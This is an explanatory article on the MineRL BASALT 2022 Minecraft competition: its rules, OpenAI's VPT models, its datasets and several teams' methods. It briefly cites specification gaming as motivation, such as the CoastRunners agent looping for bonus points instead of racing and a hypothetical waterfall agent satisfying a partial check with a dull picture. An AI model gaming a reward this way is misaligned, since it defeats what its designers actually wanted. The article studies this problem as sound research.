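# The MineRL BASALT 2022 competition built on OpenAI's Video PreTraining models

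## What the competition asked for and who ran it

MineRL BASALT 2022 was a contest at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine-learning research conferences. Sixty-three teams entered to build agents, programs that act on their own, for four tasks in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and rebuilding a world made of blocks. MineRL is the research software that connects agents to the game, and BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". The organizers described each task in a short paragraph of English, supplied no automatic way of scoring it, and asked people to watch recordings of the agents and decide which had done better. They also gave every team the Video PreTraining (VPT) models, which OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft from online video. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their retrospective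 on the contest, that it was meant to promote research on fine-tuning from human feedback. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further for a narrower purpose.

### The trouble with written rewards

The usual way to train an agent by trial and error starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how well the agent is doing. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, which chooses actions based on what the agent has observed, to raise that score. The score can rise without the designer getting what they wanted. In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) give the example of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which an agent pursuing a high score learned to loop endlessly, collecting bonus items, and never finished the race. They argue that training treats the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour in every situation, including those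 its designer never considered, when it is only one, possibly flawed, piece of evidence about what the designer wanted.

The organisers' remedy was to train the agent on human feedback, by which they meant any information from people about the wanted behaviour. This includes demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, with the screen image and the keys and mouse movements at each step (Minecraft runs at twenty steps a second). It also includes comparisons, where someone watches two recordings and picks the better one, and corrections, where someone points to a moment and says what the agent should have done instead. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which needs no reward function and trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation.

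This matters most for fuzzy tasks, where people can judge success but can't easily define it in a formula or program. Shah and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without noticing that she will then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent before buying it. Nobody could list in advance every situation when an assistant should stop and ask, but most people would recognize one. Shah and colleagues see the same difficulty in regulation. Legislators cannot define "fair" or "safe" precisely enough for a program, but they could require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person would call fair. The researchers concede that reasonable people disagree, and that the technique can only match a particular person's view.

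The organizers chose Minecraft because older test environments tend to steer agents towards the intended goal. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven by curiosity alone, with no reward, still scores well. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward whatever it did reached about a third of an expert's score, because surviving earns points. Such environments are therefore a poor test of whether an agent has learned a goal from people. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, and the game does not push them towards any particular one.

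Human judging follows from the same idea. Rohin Shah, the lead organizer of the 2021 round, explained in a newsletter that if a program could evaluate the agents, someone could turn it into a reward function, which would defeat the point of the tasks. When a reader suggested scoring parts of the tasks automatically, Shah acknowledged that the organizers could have avoided this problem by evaluating agents with in-game information that entrants were not allowed to use. They considered doing so but did not come up with tasks they liked as much.

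### Four tasks and a shovel

The 2022 contest also had an introductory track with a single task, obtaining a diamond shovel. The task is hard, but success is unambiguous. Minecraft has a fixed chain of steps for it, from wood through stone and iron to diamond, and a program can detect which step the agent has reached. The organizers could therefore write a reward function, with points for each new stage and 2,048 for the shovel. An agent's score was its best result in twenty attempts. Milani and colleagues say the track was meant to familiarize new users with the software, not to draw serious competition.

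The four tasks of the main contest had no reward function. The agent presses the Escape key to signal that it has finished a task.

| Task | Where the agent starts | What it carries | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | Nothing specified | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | Water bucket, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | In or near a village | Fences, gates, carrots, wheat, wheat seeds | 5 minutes |
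| BuildVillageHouse | In or near a village of any type | Building materials for different landscapes | 12 minutes |

For FindCave, the agent must look for a cave and end the episode once it is inside. Digging down from the surface does not count. The animal pen must stand next to a village house, hold at least two animals, all of the same kind, and have a gate that players can easily use. The food is for luring the animals. The agent may kill a stray sheep that wanders in among the cows, but it may not harm the village by stealing animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

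The same prohibition applies to the house, which the agent must build in the style of the village and in an appropriate spot. The agent must then turn slowly so that the walls and roof are visible. The organizers preferred slight deviations from the neighbouring houses to an exact copy. This rules out a block-by-block comparison with a neighbouring house, the one check that might have been easy to program.

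The waterfall task is the clearest example of one that a program can check only in part. The agent has to "build a beautiful waterfall", then move to a good spot and "take a scenic picture" of it by pressing the Escape key. Given the game's internal data, a program could confirm that the agent had emptied its bucket and that water was flowing downhill. But an agent trained on that check could empty the bucket over the nearest ledge and take its picture facing a rock. A stricter rule might require a longer drop or a minimum share of water in the frame, but it would still accept many dull pictures and probably reject some good ones. A person can look at two pictures and say which is nicer, and Shah and colleagues wanted judges to consider both whether there was a waterfall and how pleasing the picture was.

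Imitating people is not enough either. On the 2021 contest page, AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the organizers wrote that their own behavioural-cloning agent did not seem to understand that it should make a waterfall. The recorded players spend most of their time getting around the hills and only a tiny fraction pouring water, so an agent that imitates them mostly walks. The organizers' agent also had no memory, which made it hard for it to tell its own waterfall from one that was already there.

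### From the 2021 round to the 2022 round

The first BASALT contest, at NeurIPS 2021, set the same four tasks in much the same format: a description in English, 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, free choice of method, and human judges. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed it was the first contest to test learning from human feedback on tasks that require a sequence of decisions. It showed that such a contest could work. Teams tried quite different methods, and they had few questions about the rules, since any way of solving the tasks counted as progress.

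It also showed how hard the tasks were for agents that had to learn everything, including how to walk, from a few dozen recordings. Even the best entries did much worse than people at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easy task. Only about five teams did something other than modify or extend the organizers' behavioural-cloning code, and none of the top teams asked people for feedback during training. Shah and colleagues suspected that the absence of a reward put people off, because entrants had no quick way to tell whether a change helped. They recommended better tutorials, easier installation and more example solutions.

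AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, the launch post on the website that hosted the contest, listed what was new. The largest change was the pretrained models, and the contest's subtitle changed from "Learning from Human Feedback" to "Fine-Tuning from Human Feedback" to match. Agents now saw the game as a human player does and controlled it with a keyboard and mouse, so to make a tool they had to open the inventory and move the pointer around in it. The organizers added the introductory track and set aside prize money for interesting research that did not rank at the top. With OpenAI, they also released more than 600 hours of demonstrations of the four tasks and their own baseline entry, a VPT model fine-tuned on those demonstrations by behavioural cloning.

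Participation rose from 37 teams, 358 people and 271 submissions in 2021 to 63 teams, 446 people and 504 submissions in 2022, according to Milani and colleagues. Shah and colleagues had reported about 300 registered participants for 2021, with ten teams submitting something for every task. The later retrospective attributes part of the rise in submissions to the introductory track and suggests that the extra entrants were mostly less experienced teams, so the increase is better evidence of wider interest than of stronger competition.

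### Organizers, funders and dates

NeurIPS listed nine organizers: Anssi Kanervisto of Microsoft Research, Stephanie Milani of Carnegie Mellon University, Karolis Ramanauskas (then independent, and at the University of Bath by the time of the retrospective), Byron Galbraith of Seva Inc., Steven Wang of ETH Zürich, Sander Schulhoff of the University of Maryland, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Houghton had also co-written OpenAI's paper on the VPT models. Fei Fang, Kianté Brantley, Andrew Critch, Sam Devlin and Oriol Vinyals were advisers.

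The money came from the FTX Future Fund, Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it contributed $155,000, according to *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's list of awards. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit, was to administer the grant. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, during the contest. BERI returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings, though the notice on the Effective Altruism Forum does not mention individual grants.

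The first post on the contest's forum, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, dates from 9 May 2022. The launch announcement followed on 25 July, and on 3 November the organizers asked teams to select the submission they wanted judged. The conference session took place online on 6 December, according to the NeurIPS schedule. That left about a month for evaluation. Shah and colleagues had recommended at least three months after a rushed finish in 2021. NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022) confirms that the results were still preliminary on the day of the session. The retrospective appeared in March 2023.

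### Rules, budgets and prizes

Entrants could use any method. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* explicitly allowed hand-written rules for moving the player and computer vision for spotting objects. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, the organizers' NeurIPS abstract, said they expected people to fine-tune the supplied models, but they did not require it. A team could therefore win without doing the kind of research the contest was meant to promote.

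The main prohibition was against using hidden game state. An agent could use what the competition's interface provided, but it could not query the simulator for the distance to the nearest tree or for which blocks were behind the agent. The organizers wanted methods that would carry over to real-world robots, which have to work such things out from what they see.

Other rules limited the advantage of having more data or computers. Each team had to submit its training code along with its trained agents, and the organizers retrained the potential winners' agents themselves after deleting any file above 30 MB from the submission. The VPT models and the contest's demonstrations were already on the machine and did not count towards the limit. A team could add up to 30 MB of its own data, or another public model of that size, provided that the model was available by 1 July 2022 and had not been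 trained on Minecraft data. Training for all four tasks together had to take no more than four days on one machine with 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and an Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014. If a retrained agent was significantly worse than the original and nobody could find a legitimate reason, the team was disqualified.

Training code could also request up to ten hours of human feedback across the four tasks. The organizers supplied remote contractors, who had to be able to give the feedback after reading at most ten pages of instructions. Time spent waiting for a contractor did not count toward the four-day limit. AIcrowd warned that contractors might find it hard to play Minecraft well over a remote connection, so comparisons must have been safer to request than new demonstrations.

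The ordinary prizes came to $20,000. The top three teams in the human evaluation received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and $1,000 went to people who helped other participants. The remaining $5,000 was for research contributions. According to the launch post, these could include informative failures, such as evidence that having people correct an agent's behaviour does not help. In the end, each of the five advisers picked one team to receive $1,000.

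The organizers also offered a $100,000 "Blue Sky award" for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. An agent reached human level on a task if evaluators preferred its recordings to human demonstrations at least half the time. If several submissions qualified, they would share the money equally.

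## The Video PreTraining models that entrants started from

OpenAI built the VPT models to test whether an agent could learn as language models do, from the huge amount of material already online. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. But a video of someone playing Minecraft doesn't show which keys the player pressed or how they moved the mouse, so a policy has no actions to imitate. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) presented a cheap way to fill in the missing actions.

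### Labelling 70,000 hours of video

OpenAI began by paying freelancers $20 an hour to play Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from a stretch of video which action the player took at each step. The model processes 128 frames at once, a little over six seconds of play, including frames from after the action. It correctly predicted 90.6% of keypresses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements on recordings held out of training.

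Working out a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. A player standing in front of a tree might chop it, walk around it or open their inventory, and a model can't predict which without some idea of the player's goal. But if the following frames show the view swinging left, the player moved the mouse left, whatever their goal. The inverse dynamics model only has to learn how the game responds to its controls, while a policy has to learn the range of things people do. Baker and colleagues found the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times more data-efficient than behavioural cloning. They also found that training it on more than 100 hours of recordings, which cost about $2,000, did little to improve the policies that learned from its labels.

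Web searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it showed another mode of the game, or had a channel logo or the player's face over the picture. The researchers paid crowdworkers to sort 8,800 still images, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the remaining video with actions.

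The last step was ordinary behavioural cloning on a very large scale. The policy is a network with about 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training minimizes this sum over the steps of each video:

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the frame at step t, and aₜ is the action that the inverse dynamics model assigned to it. π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action, given only the frames up to and including step t. A step adds about 0.7 to the sum if the policy gives the labelled action a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the policy to do what people do in each situation, about as often as they do it, whether or not it is good play. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

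People press nothing in about 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy idled much more, often over 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore deleted the idle frames from the training data.

### From crafting tables to diamonds

Even without further training, the policy could do things that an agent almost never discovers by trial and error. To get one log from a tree, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses it at random half the time has a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this. The VPT model chopped trees, made the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, a sequence that takes a proficient player about 50 seconds. It also swam, hunted animals and took items from village chests. But it rarely did the harder things, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the paid players.

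Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 420 hours of recordings of players who had been asked to build a simple house in ten minutes. Afterward it made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks, and it made stone tools for the first time. If the 213-fold increase uses the same measure as the earlier rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the fine-tuned model made about 40 an hour, far more than the players did. These results don't show that it could build a house, which was one of the contest's tasks. OpenAI reported only that it sometimes saw "some rudimentary shelter construction". Many of the players had spent their first two minutes making tools, and the model seems to have learned this early stage better than the building that followed.

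Baker and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward function. The agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, and it earned points for each item along the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe. An agent that started from random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably, while one that started from the VPT model got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces. The best agent started from a VPT model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of games. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People trying to make the same pickaxe reached those stages in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported an agent making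 a diamond pickaxe before.

This success depended on a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy. Reinforcement learning can erase skills that do not yet earn anything. The VPT model had seen people smelt iron in furnaces, for instance, but that knowledge is worth nothing to an agent that is still learning to chop wood, and each update may overwrite a little of it. The researchers therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

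ρ × KL(pretrained policy, current policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight ρ sets how strongly a difference is penalized. It started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.027. This kept the agent close to human play early on and gave it more freedom later. When the agent had not yet learned which actions earned reward, the penalty pushed it to act like a person instead of pressing keys at random.

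Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 of the roughly 1.3 million episodes. The agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which its starting model could already obtain. The researchers compared just one training run of each kind, but they tried five learning rates for the version without the penalty and kept the best.

### A player that takes no instructions

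The model chooses each action from the frames it has seen, and it has no input for a command such as "find a cave". Baker and colleagues tried to add one by fine-tuning a mid-sized model on captioned video, so that it could connect what players said with what they did. The sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" made the agent collect more seeds, and "I'm going to explore" made it travel farther from its starting point, but "I'm going to make a house" had no convincing effect. When the text specified a wooden pickaxe but the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would have.

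The researchers judged this steering too weak to be useful in practice, and OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the page that accompanies the released code, does not list the captioned version among its downloads. Entrants therefore had to train the model further for each task or write code around it to control what it did and when.

Fine-tuned agents could keep habits from the supplied model. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) describes agents fine-tuned to find caves that quite often began by chopping trees. The paper attributes the habit's persistence to the small number of recordings used in fine-tuning, and the habit itself to diamond-hunting data in the supplied model's training. That does not match Baker and colleagues' account, in which the general model learned from ordinary survival play. Their video searches favoured beginners starting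 new worlds, who usually need wood first, and this would explain the habit just as well.

### Why the organizers supplied them

With VPT, teams no longer had to teach an agent to walk, as they had in 2021, and could spend their effort on directing it. Developers of language models already worked this way, first training a model to predict text and then using people's judgements to steer it towards useful answers. Milani and colleagues observed that few researchers had applied this second step to large pretrained models outside language. To their knowledge, BASALT 2022 was the first contest to test it on tasks that require a sequence of decisions. The organizers' NeurIPS abstract described the general problem as how to harness the capabilities of pretrained models "towards useful tasks".

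Unlike a language model, VPT could not take typed instructions. It was also a fairly weak player, making one crafting table every five hours. A model that played Minecraft as well as a person would already have the skills for all four tasks, and fine-tuning would only need to bring them out. VPT probably had to learn parts of the tasks from scratch, such as luring two cows into a pen and shutting the gate.

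### What entrants received

OpenAI released the general model in three sizes, with about 71 million, 248 million and 0.5 billion parameters. It also released versions it had fine-tuned on house-building or early-game play, and three it had trained by reinforcement learning to pursue the diamond pickaxe. Anssi Kanervisto, one of the contest's organizers, and others prepared a simplified version of the code so that entrants could run the models. According to the launch post on AIcrowd, teams could fine-tune a model for a whole task or use it for only part of the behaviour.

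Before fine-tuning, Baker and colleagues' smallest model did better in the game than their largest. After they fine-tuned all three on the house-building recordings, the order reversed. They suspected that the larger models had adapted too closely to the look of web video and recovered quickly once trained on images from the game software itself.

The organizers' baseline started from the smallest model, according to a copy of its installation notes on the software directory kandi, *basalt-2022-behavioural-cloning-baseline*. The baseline used no human feedback apart from the demonstrations. The small model was easier to run on modest hardware, but the house-building experiment suggests that a larger one would have gained more from fine-tuning. OpenAI also published a rough fine-tuning script for home computers. The script trained the model on one step at a time to save memory, so errors at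 one step could not be used to improve what the model remembered from earlier steps.

Twenty contractors, with help from three of the organizers, recorded the demonstrations between April and July 2022. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a later paper on the contest's data, gave these figures:

| Task | Recorded attempts | Hours | Average length | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
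| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |

The dataset contains 361 hours of recordings, although the retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives more than 600. The lower figure is much better supported. The dataset has 26 million frames, which is 361 hours at 20 frames a second, and the $10,000 that the organizers set aside to pay contractors $20 an hour would have covered only 500 hours. The dataset paper and OpenAI's download page both put the recordings at roughly 150 gigabytes per task, so they probably describe the same collection. The four tasks together come to about 600 gigabytes, and perhaps someone wrote hours instead of gigabytes.

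The last column counts an attempt as a success if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. Nobody checked every recording for quality. Milani and colleagues found 67 cave recordings in which one player reached a cave, failed to stop, and went looking for other caves. In a few waterfall recordings, the player finished the waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes. These cases make up less than 1% of the data. But even a good recording shows the player deciding to stop only once, in a cave search that lasts 1,200 frames on average.

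Entrants could also download OpenAI's contractor recordings, but under AIcrowd's rules these counted towards the 30 MB limit on what a team could add. Most of the contest's videos run at about 4 megabits a second, so 30 MB holds about one minute of play.

### Four days against 14 billion frames

A team that tried to repeat OpenAI's diamond training would have run out of time long before finishing. Baker and colleagues' reinforcement learning used about 14 billion frames (16.8 billion according to their appendix). One game at normal speed produces 20 frames a second, or about 6.9 million in the four days the rules allowed for retraining, which is roughly 2,000 times fewer.

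The calculation is only an illustration, because the game can run faster than normal and a computer can run several copies at once. But OpenAI had used 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for about six days, while entrants had one GPU and 12 CPU cores, a gap too large for any plausible speed-up to close.

Imitation came much closer to fitting within the contest's compute limit. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on house-building play in about six hours with 16 Nvidia A100 graphics processors, or 96 processor-hours. Entrants also had 96 processor-hours, as four days on one card, but their K80 was far slower than an A100. The limit therefore favoured teams that imitated the demonstrations over teams that wanted to learn a reward from people and then train against it, even though the second approach was closer to what the organizers hoped to see.

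### Later uses

The organizers, Milani and colleagues, later wrote that VPT's size makes it difficult to fine-tune on new tasks. The code they released with the dataset instead trains a policy on VPT's embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent its visual input. MineStudio, a software toolkit for Minecraft agents, includes VPT, and CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models* has an example of fine-tuning it.

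By 2023 other researchers had built Minecraft agents, such as Voyager and Ghost in the Minecraft, on large language models. Unlike VPT, these agents can take a goal in words. Milani and colleagues pointed out that they also read the blocks and items around them directly from the game. BASALT's rules forbid this.

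## How five teams used the models

Five teams won prizes, and they used the VPT model in three ways. GoUp used it to move the agent around while other software did the rest of the task. UniTeam and voggite used only its embeddings, which are numerical summaries of its visual input. KAIROS and KABasalt set out to train the network further on people's preferences.

| Team | Prize | Role of the VPT model | Human feedback |
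|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | First place | Walking and exploring | Cave demonstrations, hand-labelled images |
| UniTeam | Second place, research prize | Embeddings for a search | Demonstrations |
| voggite | Third place | Embeddings for a small policy | Demonstrations |
| KAIROS | Research prize | Network to train further | Demonstrations, comparisons |
| KABasalt | Research prize | Network to train further | Demonstrations, with comparisons planned |

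### GoUp's walking model and hand-written program

GoUp came from Fuxi AI Lab, part of the Chinese game company NetEase. The team noticed that in all four tasks, the agent walks around, looks for a target such as a cave, and then does something there. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp wrote ordinary code for the parts a person could describe explicitly and trained networks for the rest.

In the animal-pen task, GoUp used a VPT model to control the agent's walking. The team had fine-tuned the model by imitation on the FindCave recordings, which suit this purpose because they consist mostly of exploring. YOLOv5, an object-detection network, located animals in the image and identified their species. MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, detected ground flat enough for a fence.

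A script then checked any promising spot by having the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. The script could also make the agent dig or place blocks to level the ground. If the spot still wasn't flat, the agent walked on and tried somewhere else. A finite state machine, a hand-written set of stages with rules for moving between them, set which component controlled the agent.

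GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions to build the house's pillars, walls and doors, and used the game image to choose the next sequence. These sequences go wrong if the agent stands at a slight angle to the blocks. Minecraft images contain many straight lines, so GoUp corrected the angle with a Hough transform, a standard method for finding such lines.

To train the detectors, the team hand-labelled 25,750 images from the demonstration videos: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground (half of them showing it) and 1,750 for mountain tops (only 250 showing one). At five seconds an image, this would take about 36 hours. The ten-hour limit on contractors' feedback did not apply because the team did the labelling itself beforehand.

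These labels are human feedback only in a loose sense. They were used to train the agent to recognize a cave or a cow, but its programmers decided what it should do on finding one, so a fifth task would need new code. Milani and colleagues later analyzed the judges' answers and found that GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves but struggled to find the caves themselves, which they suspected was due to the cave detector.

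### UniTeam's search through the recordings

UniTeam, a group from universities in Finland, Germany and India, built an agent that searches the demonstrations for a situation similar to its own and copies what the player did next. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022) describe this method, which does not involve training a policy, in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*.

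UniTeam calls a run of consecutive frames, together with the player's actions, a situation. The VPT model combines the current frame with its memory of the previous 128 and produces 1,024 numbers. Its last layers normally turn these numbers into one of 8,641 key combinations and one of 121 mouse movements. UniTeam instead used the numbers themselves as an embedding of the situation. It ran the recordings through the model in advance and stored the embeddings with the actions.

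During play, the agent works as follows:

1. It embeds its current situation with the same model.
2. It finds the stored situation at the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. For the short lists (3, 5) and (4, 2), the distance is 1 + 3 = 4.
3. It copies the recorded player's actions one step at a time, and after each step it measures the distance again between its own situation and the player's.
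4. It searches again once the distance passes 0.35, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds) in any case.

Measuring the distance at every step helps the agent get past obstacles. If the recorded player walked forward but the agent has a tree in its way, the two views soon differ and the agent switches to another recording. The agent also stands still for the first second of each episode because an embedding based on a single frame carries little information.

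Malato and colleagues reported that when the two situations had diverged, a new search cut the average distance from 0.37 to between 0.16 and 0.18. This is weak evidence for the method, because a search that picks the closest match will nearly always reduce the distance, whether or not the copied actions suit the task.

The method assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, but VPT's embeddings seem to capture mainly how things look. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* includes a plot of the embeddings in which similar scenery from different players' recordings clusters together. A player about to build a pen and a player who has just finished one may be looking at the same meadow. The model can use its memory to distinguish them only if the building happened in the last six seconds or so.

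### The search against fine-tuning

Malato, Leopold and colleagues later ran a better test of the search in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), comparing it with VPT models they had fine-tuned by behavioural cloning. Each method used the same 100 cave recordings, less than 2% of those available. The agents played in 20 worlds, and the researchers repeated the test three times. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to produce play that a second network cannot distinguish from a person's.

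| Agent | Success at finding caves | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 43.3% (± 4.7) | 32 minutes |
| Small VPT model, fine-tuned | 28.3% (± 10.3) | 108 minutes |
| Medium VPT model, fine-tuned | 33.4% (± 4.7) | 135 minutes |
| Large VPT model, fine-tuned | 23.5% (± 15.5) | 212 minutes |
| GAIL | 0% | 347 minutes |

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in the 2023 preprint, the search scored 40%, and the small, medium and large models scored 15%, 25% and 30%. The search came first in both versions, but the large model went from the best of the fine-tuned agents to the worst, so the results are little help in choosing a size.

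The main weakness is that an image classifier judged success. An agent succeeded if the classifier labelled 100 frames in a row, or five seconds of play, as showing a cave. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on validation images, and scattered errors would rarely produce 100 wrong labels in a row. But an agent could also pass without finding a cave by walking through a dark place for a long time, or by digging a hole, which the contest did not allow. The preprint mentions both problems and says the researchers looked at some unusual cases by hand.

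The test was also easier than the contest. The researchers chose worlds they knew had caves, and they disabled the Escape key, so no agent had to recognize that it had finished. The comparison also probably favoured the search because the researchers used only 100 recordings. Contest entrants had more than fifty times as many, and fine-tuning might have benefited more than the search from the rest.

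The search has the advantage of being able to take on a new task without retraining. For the preprint, the researchers recorded 100 attempts at each of several short tasks from MineDojo, another Minecraft benchmark. Only the search agent ever completed the two combat tasks, against a spider and a zombie. On the two harvesting tasks, it matched the fine-tuned models or trailed them by about five percentage points.

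### voggite's small policy

The third-placed team, voggite, included Shu Ishida of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. It kept behavioural cloning, but ran every demonstration through the VPT model only once, saved the embeddings, and trained a small policy to predict the player's actions from them. Trying a new idea then took much less computation, because the team only had to retrain the small policy.

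voggite also addressed how rarely players pour water in the waterfall recordings, a problem that had held back the organizers' 2021 agent. An average recording has about 1,680 frames. If the player pours the water in only one of them, a policy that never pours is still right about pouring in 99.9% of frames. voggite therefore gave rare actions more weight in training. If the weight were inversely proportional to how often an action occurs, for example, the one pouring frame would count as much as the other 1,679 together.

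Some actions also mark the start of a new stage. Once the water is flowing, for example, the player should climb down and find a good view. voggite wrote rules by hand that changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions after one of these trigger actions. After the agent started building, for instance, a rule made it less likely to walk forward. The team hoped to replace the rules with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns when to switch between stages.

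voggite's approach had some influence afterwards. According to Milani and colleagues, it inspired the training example that the organizers released with the contest's dataset.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Demonstrations show an agent what people did, but not which of its own attempts was better. Preference learning adds this information by fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of recordings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

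The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the network's rewards for the two clips, summed over each clip's steps. Suppose the agent pours water off a cliff in clip 1 and walks past the cliff in clip 2, and that R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%.

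Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks the waterfall and 1.31 if they pick the walk. When they pick the walk, training moves the two rewards closer together and, after enough such choices, reverses their order. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

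People also make mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which would lower the 73% to about 71%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes the basic formula as the foundation of the standard reward model.

Preference learning is harder to apply to the BASALT tasks than its earlier successes suggest, because the results take longer to judge. In the 2017 experiments, contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. BASALT's ten hours, divided equally, would give each task two and a half hours, enough for at least 1,800 comparisons at that speed. But nobody can judge from two seconds of video whether a house matches its village. If a contractor had to watch two one-minute cave searches for each comparison,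 the same time would allow only 75 comparisons.

### KAIROS and KABasalt

KAIROS, a team mostly from the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to make up for the shortage of comparisons by learning from demonstrations at the same time. Its algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), trains a critic, a network that estimates the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now. This estimate is called the Q-value, and the policy learns to favour actions with high Q-values.

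The imitation half of PIQL comes from *IQ-Learn* (2021). Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations usually alternate between estimating the reward and training an agent on it. IQ-Learn avoids this loop because, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of Q-values, so an algorithm can learn the Q-values directly and calculate the reward from them. If an action has a Q-value of 5 and the situation it leads to is worth 4, the reward for the action must be 1 (ignoring the usual small discount on later rewards). Training raises this implied reward for the demonstrators' actions relative to the agent's.

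KAIROS added a second term to the critic's loss. In outline:

critic loss = imitation term + (Q(o, a) − [r(o, a) + γV(o′)])²

Here r(o, a) is the reward, learned from people's comparisons, for taking action a after observation o. V(o′) is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and γ is the discount. If r is 1, γV is 4 and the critic's current estimate Q is 3, the second term is (3 − 5)² = 4, and training moves Q towards 5. A single critic has to fit both the demonstrations and the comparisons, which can disagree. For example, the imitation term would push the agent towards staring at its finished waterfall, as a few demonstrators did, but a person comparing clips would probably judge that clip worse.

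The team added an output to the VPT network for the learned reward, so the reward model did not have to learn to process images from scratch. People compared recordings of the agent's practice, which also supplied the agent's data for the imitation term. Two further penalties kept the policy stable, one for straying from the demonstrators' actions and one for changing too much between successive rounds of training. Unlike OpenAI's penalty in the diamond experiments, the second penalty limits only the change in each round, so many small changes could still move the policy far from the original model.

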